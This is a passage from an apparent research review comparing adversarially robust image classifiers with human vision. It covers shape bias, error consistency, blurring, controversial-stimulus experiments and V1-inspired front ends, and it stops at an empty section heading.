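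Real networks also give many answers that match neither cue. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested six networks on 1,200 images in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, and only 669 to 877 of the images counted towards the score, depending on the network. Their robust ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.70, so it must have named the shape on roughly 39% to 51% of all the images. Ten people named it on 78% on average, according to figures in Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), *Beyond accuracy*. The robust network is therefore further from people than their shape biases of 0.70 and 0.96 suggest.

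### Adversarial training increases reliance on shape

The first systematic evidence came from Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*. They damaged either the texture or the shape in ordinary test photographs, rather than using the cue-conflict test, and measured each network's accuracy on the images it had originally classified correctly. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a standard ResNet-18 got 7% of these images right after style transfer had replaced the textures, while nine adversarially trained versions got 15% to 21%. The difference was smaller on Caltech-256, another set of photographs, where the standard network got 17% and the adversarially trained ones got 20% to 23%.

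Robust networks also have lower clean accuracy, which could have affected the comparison. Zhang and Zhu therefore included an undertrained standard network with clean accuracy similar to the robust networks'. It did no better than the fully trained standard network on the altered textures, so low clean accuracy doesn't explain the robust networks' advantage. When they cut photographs into squares and shuffled the squares, which destroys the overall shape but keeps most of the texture, the robust networks usually lost more accuracy than the standard ones.

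Chen and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test on three architectures, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 3. They also tested accuracy on altered photographs, using only those whose originals both versions of an architecture had classified correctly. The table gives the standard network's percentage first and the robust network's second.

| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
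|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 26 → 65 | 25 → 66 | 22 → 70 |
| Accuracy on black-and-white versions | 20 → 35 | 43 → 45 | 17 → 54 |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 8 → 9 | 10 → 24 | 4 → 22 |
| Accuracy with altered textures | 6 → 9 | 14 → 13 | 11 → 16 |
| Accuracy with shuffled squares | 35 → 17 | 50 → 31 | 58 → 34 |
| Accuracy under 15 common corruptions | 35 → 45 | 58 → 39 | 57 → 49 |

Shape bias rose sharply in all three architectures, but recognition of images without useful texture improved less consistently. Even the robust ResNet-50 recognised fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes. Under common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, two of the three robust networks did worse than their standard counterparts. A network can therefore have a strong bias towards shape when shape and texture conflict, but still recognise objects rather poorly from shape alone.

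The preference for shape doesn't seem to come from units that detect whole shapes either. Chen and colleagues labelled the networks' hidden units by the kinds of image region that activate them. Adversarial training made units more likely to detect simple features, such as colours and textures, and less likely to detect objects. The robust networks presumably recognise shapes by combining many simple features.

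*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models, including five ResNet-50s with ℓ2 training budgets of 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Shape bias rose with every increase in the budget, and the most robust of the five had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the other models. But the networks became more vulnerable to random distortions as the budget grew. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

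Some much larger models now have a stronger shape bias than robust networks, without adversarial training. For example, ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion weights, scores 0.87, and the image generator Imagen scores 0.99 when used as a classifier. Simpler changes to training can also increase shape bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that distorting the colours of training images and adding noise and blur makes networks rely substantially less on texture.

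### Measuring whether errors coincide

Two observers can both prefer shape and still find different images difficult. Error consistency tests for this by comparing their right and wrong answers image by image. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann measure it with Cohen's κ, a statistic that researchers in medicine and the social sciences use to compare two people's ratings:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

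Here c_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, c_exp is the share expected by chance, and p₁ and p₂ are the observers' accuracies. A κ of 0 means the errors coincide as often as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they coincide completely.

Suppose two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images, so c_exp is 0.68. If they are both right on 68 images and both wrong on 8, c_obs is 0.76 and κ is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25. They share 8 errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance, but 12 of each observer's 20 errors are on images the other gets right. The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. If one calls a blurred bear a dog and the other calls it an oven, they still count as agreeing.

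On cue-conflict images, where only the shape counts as correct, κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and a standard ResNet-50. The low value partly reflects the difference in accuracy. The ResNet-50 named the shape on 18% of the images and people did so on 78%, so the two had to disagree on at least 60%. The highest possible κ for those accuracies is

$$\frac{0.40-0.32}{1-0.32}\approx 0.12$$

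A score of 0.068 is more than half of that maximum. κ will be low if a network's accuracy is very different from people's, even if the same images are hard for both.

The best evidence that shape bias makes errors more human-like comes from an appendix to *Beyond accuracy*, where Geirhos and colleagues compared networks trained with different amounts of style-transferred images. As shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.81, κ with people on cue-conflict images rose from 0.066 to 0.195. Part of this increase is probably because networks that follow shape more often are also closer to people's accuracy on this test, which raises the maximum possible κ. These networks were not adversarially trained, so the result doesn't show that shape bias has the same effect in robust networks.

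### The errors of robust networks

The 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues included adversarially trained networks. It used 17 sets of unusual images and 85,120 answers from 90 people. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. On sketches, the adversarially trained networks made errors similar to those of standard networks, self-supervised networks and transformers. People's errors resembled one another's but not those of this large group of models. The networks that came closest to people on sketches, including CLIP, had trained on hundreds of millions of images.

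Across five of the image sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), accuracy almost perfectly predicted how consistent a model's errors were with people's. On the other twelve, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. Increasing shape bias doesn't reliably make errors more human-like. For example, ViT-22B, which was not adversarially trained, has a much stronger shape bias than one large CLIP model (0.87 against 0.60) but slightly lower error consistency with people (0.26 against 0.28). Adversarial training alone also made Berrios and Deza's transformer a poorer match to behaviour.

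Qian and colleagues dispute part of this evidence. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the networks' 1,000 ImageNet categories to 16 by averaging the probabilities of related ones. Qian and colleagues reanalysed data on edge drawings and found that this averaging made networks strongly favour certain answers. Networks that share such a bias make many of the same errors, even if they have little else in common. When Qian and colleagues replaced the averaging with a separately fitted classifier, the very high error consistency between networks largely disappeared.

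The objection makes it less certain that robust networks process sketches the same way as standard ones. But robust networks were no closer to monkeys than standard ones in Qian and colleagues' comparison, so the objection gives no reason to think that robust networks make human-like errors.

### Comparing images of equal difficulty

An average over many kinds of distortion can also hide large differences. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, went back to the human data from the 2021 benchmark and ordered the distortions by how difficult people found them. Their score is

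$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

where l is a person's accuracy p on the scale ln(p/(1 − p)), the bars denote averages over people, and s is the standard deviation between people on undistorted images. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and s is 0.5, Δ is about −3.1. A certain amount of blur and a certain loss of contrast can then count as equally difficult, although their physical settings have nothing in common.

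Xu and colleagues found four levels of difficulty, ranging from nearly normal recognition to guessing. When people are only guessing, their errors can't be usefully compared with a model's. The ranking of models changed between the two middle levels. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than transformers under moderate distortion, but less human-like errors under severe distortion. Under severe blur, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. Models trained on images and text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

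The models in this comparison were not adversarially trained, but the method would suit robust networks, which are often better than standard networks on blurred images and worse on several other distortions. A single average across distortions could hide both a gain and a loss in human-likeness. Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers give the *same* wrong answer, which is a stricter test than κ.

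### Ignoring fine detail as a rival explanation

Robust networks may do well on shape bias simply because they ignore fine detail. Texture consists largely of fine detail, while outlines remain visible after considerable blurring. Zhang and Zhu tested this on Caltech-256 with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail. Among photographs that each network had classified correctly before filtering, the standard network still recognised 15.8% after low-pass filtering and a robust one 71.1%. After high-pass filtering, the standard network recognised 16.5% and the robust one 3.6%. On the same dataset, the robust networks' advantage on altered textures was at most 6 percentage points, about a tenth of their advantage on blurred photographs.

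Chen and colleagues found a possible mechanism. The robust AlexNet's first-layer filters were much smoother than the standard network's. Adding fine noise to a photograph hardly changed how smooth the robust filters' output was, whereas the noise passed through the standard network's first layer.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested whether removing fine detail is enough by itself to produce human-like scores. Earlier work had attributed Imagen's human-like scores to its training as an image generator, but Imagen also shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues therefore blurred or shrank the test images for an ordinary CLIP model without changing the model.

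Their blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that follow a bell curve of width σ. It reduces the contrast of stripes with f cycles per pixel by a factor of

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

The best width was 2.5 pixels. At that width, stripes with 10 cycles across a 224-pixel-wide image keep about 78% of their contrast, and stripes with 30 cycles keep about 11%.

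| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 image sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64×64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |

Blurring gave CLIP the same shape bias and accuracy as people, and closed more than half of the gap in error consistency. It also helped almost all the other models Wolff and colleagues tried. For the last CLIP row, they searched by computer for the filter that made CLIP's errors most human-like. Like blurring, this filter mainly kept coarse detail. Its score is slightly inflated because they tested it on the same images they had used to find it.

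This is probably because people don't see all the fine detail either. The eye's optics blur the image, early visual processing weakens fine patterns further, and people are especially insensitive to them when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. When Wolff and colleagues filtered the images according to published measurements of human sensitivity, error consistency was 0.365, about the same as with the best blur.

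Wolff and colleagues calculated that a model could reach an error consistency of 0.674, well above the 0.43 between people, so there is still room for improvement. A model can exceed the human figure because each person makes some careless mistakes that nobody else makes, whereas a model could follow the majority. To reach 0.674, it would have to be only 67% accurate, since a model that is always right cannot share anyone's errors. Models probably can't reach this ceiling, because the calculation fits the best pattern of right and wrong answers to people's recorded responses, including their random slips.

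### How much of the benefit blurring could explain

Blurring could plausibly account for the whole increase in shape bias from adversarial training. With a blur of 3 pixels, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50. The networks differ in depth, so the comparison isn't exact, but it makes shape bias weak evidence that adversarial training teaches a network anything specific about objects.

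Error patterns are harder to explain this way. If adversarial training worked just like a blur in front of the network, it should also have made errors on sketches more human-like, but it apparently didn't, possibly because Wolff and colleagues blurred images only at test time. Their CLIP model had learned from sharp photographs, so blurring made it fail on some images that people also find hard. A network trained on blurred images learns to cope with blur, which changes its errors. Wolff and colleagues cite such networks whose error consistency stayed below 0.2. Robust networks probably resemble them, since they also learn to manage without fine detail and recognise blurred photographs well.

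Blur also can't easily explain the other tests' results. Preferences for coarse patterns accounted for only part of the link between robustness and V1 predictivity, and smoothing a standard network's metamers helped people recognize them less than adversarial training did. A direct test would be to show the same blurred images to a standard and a robust ResNet-50. If the robust network's advantage in shape bias disappeared, fine detail would be the likely explanation. Wolff and colleagues did not include adversarially trained networks.

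### Judging which images are similar

Similarity judgements avoid category labels altogether. A person sees a reference image and two alternatives, and chooses the alternative that looks more like the reference. A network can make the same choice by comparing its internal activity φ for the images, for instance with the distance

$$d(x,y)=1-\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(y)\|}$$

If one alternative is at a distance of 0.10 from the reference and the other is at 0.16, the first counts as the network's choice. The score is the share of these choices that match people's. Engineers call such a distance a perceptual metric, and LPIPS is a well-known example.

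Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used versions of CLIP that had undergone a form of adversarial training without labels. This training minimises

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|^2\Big]$$

where φ₀ is the original CLIP model and φ the robust one. The robust model has to give an altered photograph nearly the same representation that the original model gave the unaltered one. It therefore keeps most of what CLIP learned from images and captions, which ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet labels might not.

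Without any training on similarity judgements, the robust models agreed with people more often than existing metrics did. After further training on people's judgements, they matched but did not beat the best metrics on unaltered images. Standard models may therefore contain the features that people use to judge similarity but give them the wrong weights, which further training can correct.

The robust models kept a clear advantage when an attacker altered the images. A change too faint for people to notice can reverse a standard metric's choice, so that it no longer matches people's judgements. For images that no attacker has altered, a comparison with a standard CLIP model given blurred images would show whether the robust models match people's judgements better only because they ignore fine detail.

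## Images on which robust models disagree

Behavioural benchmarks that use sketches and blurred photographs can miss differences between networks and people that other images would reveal. Researchers can instead search for images that two networks label differently, then ask people what they see. In such tests, robust networks usually predict people's answers better than standard networks do. But when two robust networks disagree, neither predicts people's answers reliably. Other robust networks do better on the same images, though they still agree with people less than people agree with one another.

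### Why disagreements are informative

Two classifiers that each label 95% of a set of photographs correctly can differ on at most 10% of them. On the rest, where they agree, people's answers don't favor either classifier as a model of vision. Accuracy isn't a reliable guide either, because a classifier might tell pets from wild animals by traces of the different cameras people use to photograph them.

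*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) proposed making images on which two models confidently disagree. If model A labels an image 7 and model B labels it 3, a person's answer can match at most one of them, so every answer is evidence against at least one model and possibly both. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte gives the example of an image that one model labels 3 and the other labels 7, but that doesn't look like anything to people.

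For this pair of digits, the score that the search tries to raise is

$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

where p_A(7) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains a 7. Suppose A gives 0.95 to "7" and 0.02 to "3", while B gives 0.90 to "3" and 0.10 to "7". The score is then 0.90. If B gave 0.80 to "7" as well, the score would fall to 0.20, because B would partly agree with A. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of a smoothed version of this score. Starting from noise means that any recognisable shape in the final image comes from the models and not from a starting photograph.

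The method also avoids the dispute over whether an altered picture still belongs to its original class, because nobody has to decide on the correct label in advance. If the search produces a clear 7, then A has predicted people's answers and B has not.

### Digits and small photographs

Golan and colleagues compared nine models on MNIST digits and seven on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each set included two adversarially trained networks, one with an ℓ∞ budget and one with an ℓ2 budget. For every pair of models, they picked 20 controversial images. Thirty people rated the digits and 60 rated the photographs, along with some ordinary test images. For each image, people rated the probability that each of the ten categories was present. A model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over people. The supplement by Golan and colleagues gives these scores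 for CIFAR-10:

| Model | Controversial images | Ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard networks | 0.16 to 0.21 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| Robust network, ℓ∞ training budget 8/255 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Robust network, ℓ2 training budget 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Hybrid network that also models the distribution of images | 0.35 | 0.83 |

The robust networks predicted people's ratings of controversial photographs much better than the standard networks did, but were worse at predicting ratings of ordinary photographs. A benchmark made only of ordinary photographs would therefore have ranked the standard networks higher. For digits, the result depended on the norm. The ℓ2 network scored 0.57 on controversial images, compared with 0.43 to 0.50 for four standard networks, but the ℓ∞ network scored only 0.46.

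These scores depend on the other models in the set. A robust network scores well when most of the images come from pairs that include a weak model, and it might score worse among stronger ones. The instructions may also have affected the ratings. In pilot tests with photographs, some people gave zero to every category whenever an image looked unnatural. The researchers then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. Some of the ratings may therefore reflect very faint resemblances.

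Each dataset had only one pair of robust networks. Reznik and colleagues, including Golan, describe the images on which robust networks disagree as often unrecognisable to people. Such images show that both networks respond confidently to patterns that mean nothing to people. They reveal less about the boundaries between categories, because a classifier learns to tell kinds of object apart, not to reject images without any object.

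### Four robust ImageNet classifiers

Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among images that BigGAN could make. BigGAN is an image generator trained on ImageNet that turns a list of random numbers and a chosen category into a picture. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes an earlier use of a generator to get beyond small perturbation budgets. The generator made entirely new images that fooled classifiers while people still recognised the intended class. Some even fooled a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, because the guarantee covered only small changes to existing images.

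The four classifiers were a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L (a newer convolutional network), and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All had an ℓ∞ training budget of 4/255. For each image, the researchers assigned category A to one classifier and category B to another, then searched for the generator input u that minimised

$$\mathcal L(u)=-\log f_1(A\mid x(u))-\log f_2(B\mid x(u))$$

Here x(u) is the generated image, and f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to their assigned categories. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is about 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.3, the loss is about 1.21, so the search can't succeed by raising only one probability.

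The input u had 130 numbers. The first 128 controlled the details of the picture, and the last two controlled how the generator mixed the two categories. For "lion" and "race car", for example, the search could move from mostly lion to mostly race car while also changing the pose, colours and background. The search used an evolutionary method that tried 22 inputs at a time, ranked them by loss and sampled the next 22 closer to the best ones, for up to 500 rounds. This method needs only the classifiers' outputs, so a classifier gains no advantage from having gradients that are unhelpful to an attacker.

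The eight categories were four animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). Four classifiers form six pairs, and eight categories form 56 ordered pairs. Keeping the three most controversial images for each combination gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

Sixty people each saw 168 of the images, with no time limit, and ten people saw each image. They chose between the two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The researchers likewise counted whichever of the two categories a classifier scored higher as its answer. For each classifier, the table covers only the images designed to make it disagree with another.

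| Classifier | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 47.3 to 55.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% | 44.5 to 52.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 46.7 to 54.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 45.3 to 53.3% |

The majority choice of the other nine people matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. When people said they were certain, the majority choice matched their answer about 93% of the time, but the classifiers still agreed with them on only 48% to 53% of trials. On images that all ten people put in the same category, the classifiers agreed with people 45% to 55% of the time.

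### What a score of 50% can show

These figures are less damning than they look, because the design of the experiment fixes their average. The two classifiers compared on each image gave different answers, and people could choose only between those two answers, so each response matched exactly one classifier. Each of the four classifiers was used for half of the images, so their average agreement with people had to be about 50%, however human-like they were. The four figures in the table average 50.0%. The same constraint applies to the images on which everyone agreed and to the answers people were certain about.

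No classifier matched people's responses much better than the others. All four match rates were within 1.4 percentage points of 50%. If one classifier had matched people on 86% of its images, the other three would have averaged about 38%. The most lopsided pair split people's responses 57.9% to 42.1%, and none of the six pairwise splits differed significantly from equal.

Reznik and colleagues ran a simulation to check that the test could have detected a classifier that shared people's category preferences. They treated one classifier's preferences as the true preferences of a simulated population, added enough variation to match the disagreement between real people, and sampled 60 participants. The classifier agreed with these participants on 85.5% to 87.9% of trials, depending on which of the four classifiers defined the population. So a classifier with human category preferences would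 have stood out clearly, even on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

The simulation rules out that any of the four is a perfect model of the average person, but it doesn't show how far each one is from people. Four classifiers could each differ from people on only 1% of the images the generator can make, with a different 1% for each. A search for disagreements would select those rare images, one classifier would be wrong each time, and all four would again score about 50%. Four very poor models of people could get the same score.

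Some evidence suggests that the disagreements are not extremely rare. The researchers ran the search eight times for each combination of classifiers and categories, and these 2,688 runs supplied 991 of the 1,008 images they needed. At least 37% of the runs therefore ended in an image that met the basic requirement that each classifier score its own target category above the other one. But each run could try up to 11,000 images, so this figure is better evidence of how easily a search finds disagreements than of how common they are.

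A second measure is less constrained by the design because it takes confidence into account. For each person, it ranks the images from least to most confident, gives each rank a plus or minus sign according to the category chosen, and does the same for the classifier. The score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_k r_k^{\text{classifier}}\,r_k^{\text{person}}}{1^2+2^2+\dots+n^2}$$

If a person and a classifier rank three images in the same order of confidence but agree only on the one they are both surest about, S is still positive, at (9 − 4 − 1)/14, or 0.29. So a classifier that agrees with people on half the images can score above zero if its preferences are weaker on the images where they disagree. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores, 0.07 and 0.02, were not significantly above zero. The convolutional networks' confidence therefore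 predicts people's choices slightly, but far less well than other people's responses do.

### Robust classifiers outside the targeted pair

The 50% constraint does not apply to classifiers that the search did not target. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four classifiers on the images on which the other three disagreed, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. They also tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to make the images. They excluded close variants of the original four, such as smaller versions of the same networks.

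| Comparison on the 1,008 images | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 classifiers with a person | 67.3% |
| One of the 17 classifiers with another | 67.2% |

The best of the 17 models reached 73.2% and the worst 60.7%. This is stronger evidence of a mismatch with people than the 50% result, because the design didn't force these scores to be low. The gap of 14 percentage points probably understates the mismatch, because people make careless mistakes that a classifier doesn't. A classifier that always gave the majority human answer would score about 88%, higher than people score with one another.

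These percentages also let us estimate roughly how often a classifier gave the majority's answer. On average, about 88% of people chose the more popular category for an image. If a classifier gives the majority's answer on a share q of the images, its expected agreement with individual people is 0.88q + 0.12(1 − q), assuming its errors are equally common on images with strong and weak majorities. Setting this equal to 0.673 and solving for q shows that a typical robust classifier gave the majority's answer on about 73% of the images.

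More robust classifiers did not agree better with people. Across the 17 classifiers, the correlations between two measures of agreement with people and three properties (size, clean accuracy and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack) ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. Seventeen classifiers are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and all of them were fairly robust. But the four original classifiers also showed no sign of a benefit from robustness. On the images not aimed at them, the least robust of the four, ResNet-101, agreed with people significantly more often than the most robust, Swin-L.

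The study included no standard networks, so it tests whether robustness is enough for human-like categories, not whether it helps. Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that it does. Standard networks could easily be run on the same 1,008 images, since people's responses are published, but the comparison would be slightly unfair. The search for these images exploited the weaknesses of robust classifiers, so a standard network might do well just because its weaknesses are different. A fairer test would use new images on which a robust network and a standard network of the same architecture disagree.

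### Boundaries peculiar to each classifier

The untargeted classifiers' higher scores suggest that many of the errors are specific to one network. When two robust classifiers disagreed, a third usually gave the same answer as people. If they all placed their boundaries in the same wrong places, they would agree with one another and the search would rarely find a disagreement.

The errors overlap somewhat. If two classifiers each matched the majority of people on 73% of images and their errors were unrelated, they would agree with each other on about 61% of images (0.73² + 0.27²). The actual figure was 67.2%. Some images may be hard for robust networks in general, or some of the 17 may share weaknesses because they have similar designs.

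Model metamers show a similar pattern. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, late-stage metamers were more recognisable when they matched several convolutional networks at once than when they matched only one. By analogy, a vote among many robust classifiers might agree with people more often than any single classifier, but Reznik and colleagues don't report such a vote.

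One possible source of these peculiarities is the final layer, which converts a network's features into category scores. *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all* (2022) reported that networks with different architectures become more alike as they become more robust, and proposed that they tend towards a universal set of representations. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) checked this with four measures of similarity in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. On ImageNet, as the ℓ2 training budget rose from 0 to 3, the networks' activity in the last layer before the class scores became more similar, but their labels for ordinary photographs agreed less.

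Klabunde and colleagues then replaced the final layer of the most robust networks with a new one trained on the same photographs, leaving the rest of each network unchanged. The retrained networks agreed on labels more than either the original robust networks or the standard ones did, except in pairs that included a small ResNet-18. Accuracy doesn't explain the increase, because the new layers made more mistakes than the old ones, which gave them more ways to differ. Robust networks can therefore have similar features but divide them into categories differently.

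This helps to reconcile Reznik and colleagues' results with Qian and colleagues' finding that robust networks separate categories in very similar ways. Qian and colleagues fitted a new classifier to each network's features instead of using its own final layer, and their images were not designed to cause disagreement. But similar features are not necessarily human-like, and in that study the robust networks were no closer to monkeys than standard networks.

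The final layer may not be the whole explanation. The increase in similarity was inconsistent on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-category version of ImageNet. Klabunde and colleagues also used ℓ2 budgets, while Reznik and colleagues' classifiers had ℓ∞ budgets. Training new final layers for those classifiers and testing them on the 1,008 images would show directly whether agreement with people improves.

### How far the result extends

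All the classifiers Reznik and colleagues tested came from research on robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. Networks trained with ℓ2 budgets might do better. They were more effective than ℓ∞ networks at changing what people saw in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, and the ℓ2 network also did better than the ℓ∞ network on Golan and colleagues' controversial digits.

The categories were four animals and four vehicles, so more than half of the pairs combined an animal with a vehicle. The training set probably has no photographs of anything halfway between a frog and a container ship, and adversarial training doesn't teach a network where to put the boundary between them. The boundary between a lion and a golden retriever might be more human-like, because photographs contain many other animals that look a little like both. The published averages combine all the pairs, so they can't show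 whether it is.

The generated images also differ from photographs. All of them contain object-like forms, but some are hard to describe, and people had to choose one of the two labels. Ten people might all choose "lion" over "garbage truck" because of a patch that looks like fur, without any of them seeing a lion. Letting people name the images freely or answer "neither" would distinguish such agreement from recognition. People also had unlimited viewing time, which may have helped them agree, whereas most of the classifiers process an image in a single pass.

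### Whether individual people could be split in the same way

Nobody has tested people under the conditions that the four targeted classifiers faced. If an experimenter found images on which two particular people gave opposite answers, that pair would also agree with other people 50% of the time on average, because everyone else's answer to each image would match exactly one of the two. The targeted classifiers' score therefore can't show that they are less like the average person than any individual is.

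The 17 untargeted classifiers allow a better comparison, since the search targeted neither them nor the participants. The comparison is still not entirely even, because the images exploited weaknesses in robust ImageNet classifiers, the same family the 17 belong to. Images that exploited the peculiarities of a few people might also have lowered agreement between other people.

Wei and colleagues came closest to targeting individuals. In their laboratory experiment, 18 people each classified about 500 ambiguous digits, and the researchers trained a network on each person's answers. For each of 18 pairs of people, they then made about 180 new images on which the pair's two networks disagreed. The share of images on which the pair gave the two intended answers, in either order, was only about 3 percentage points higher than in the first set. Among those images, the share on which each person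 gave the answer meant for them rose by about 12 points.

These effects are small but statistically reliable, so some differences between people are stable enough to predict and exploit. They don't show how large the differences could become with a better search. Reznik and colleagues' program could test thousands of images on a classifier for every one it kept, and got exact probabilities each time. Wei and colleagues had only a few hundred answers per person and had to search using an imperfect model of that person.

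Reznik and colleagues had only one trained copy of each classifier, so they couldn't separate the effects of an architecture from chance differences between training runs. Golan and colleagues suggest training several copies of a model and treating each as an individual. Researchers could then test whether the copies differ from one another about as much as people do, and on the same images.

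## Other ways to make models robust or human-like

Most of the robust networks in these comparisons were trained adversarially, so it is hard to tell whether robustness itself makes a network more human-like or some other effect of adversarial training does. One way to find out is to make a network more like a brain and see whether it becomes more robust. It does seem to, although the gains are uneven. Another way is to train networks by quite different methods and see whether they resemble people as much as robust networks do. Several of these methods match or beat adversarial training on some tests of human-likeness, apparently with much less adversarial robustness.

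### A simulated V1 at the front of the network

Dapello, Marques and colleagues reported in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020) that networks that predicted V1 neurons better were also harder to fool with adversarial attacks. Across 30 networks, the share of variance explained in 102 macaque V1 neurons correlated at 0.85 with accuracy under very small attacks. The correlation was still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

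They then replaced the first layers of standard networks with a fixed simulation of V1, called the VOneBlock. Its filters respond to stripes in a small patch of the image, and their orientations, sizes and frequencies follow published measurements of V1 cells. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond only when the light and dark bars fall in the right places. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to the stripes wherever the bars fall. Finally, the block adds random noise whose variance equals each unit's activity, as in real neurons. It sets the average response at 0.324 spikes, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57 (√0.324), which is larger than the response itself. They trained the rest of the network on ImageNet as usual.

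| ResNet-50 | Unaltered images | Small adversarial attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained (ℓ∞ budget 4/255) | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| With VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The VOneBlock network was almost as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained network, and it lost much less accuracy on unaltered images. But the attacks in these tests changed images by at most 1/255 in ℓ∞ norm and 0.6 in ℓ2 norm. The adversarially trained network had trained on ℓ∞ changes up to four times as large, so much of its advantage doesn't show up in these tests. As the attacks grew stronger, the VOneBlock network's accuracy fell steadily and eventually reached 0%.

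Most of the gain under attack depends on the noise. Without it, accuracy fell by 30.6 percentage points, to about 20%. The versions with and without noise predicted V1 responses about equally well, so predicting V1 well is not enough to make a network robust. Likeness to V1 may still play a role, because predictivity scores usually concern a neuron's average response and don't measure whether a model is as noisy as the neuron. Noise alone is not enough either, since adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of the full improvement across attacks and corruptions.

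Noise can also make a network look more robust than it is, because it misleads the attacker's search. Dapello and colleagues countered this by averaging ten gradient estimates at every step of the attack. They also found that a network trained with noise kept more than half of its gain in robustness when they switched the noise off during the attack. However, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, could not run AutoAttack on any of the seven VOneBlock networks they tried, and suspect that the earlier results overestimated robustness. The robustness figures for these networks are therefore less certain than those for adversarially trained networks, although the failed runs don't show that a better attack would succeed.

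In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), Piper, Oliveira and Marques later put a simulated retina in front of the VOneBlock. This raised accuracy on corrupted images by 18% to 21% relative to standard networks, but they did not report results for adversarial attacks.

### Fitting networks to brain recordings

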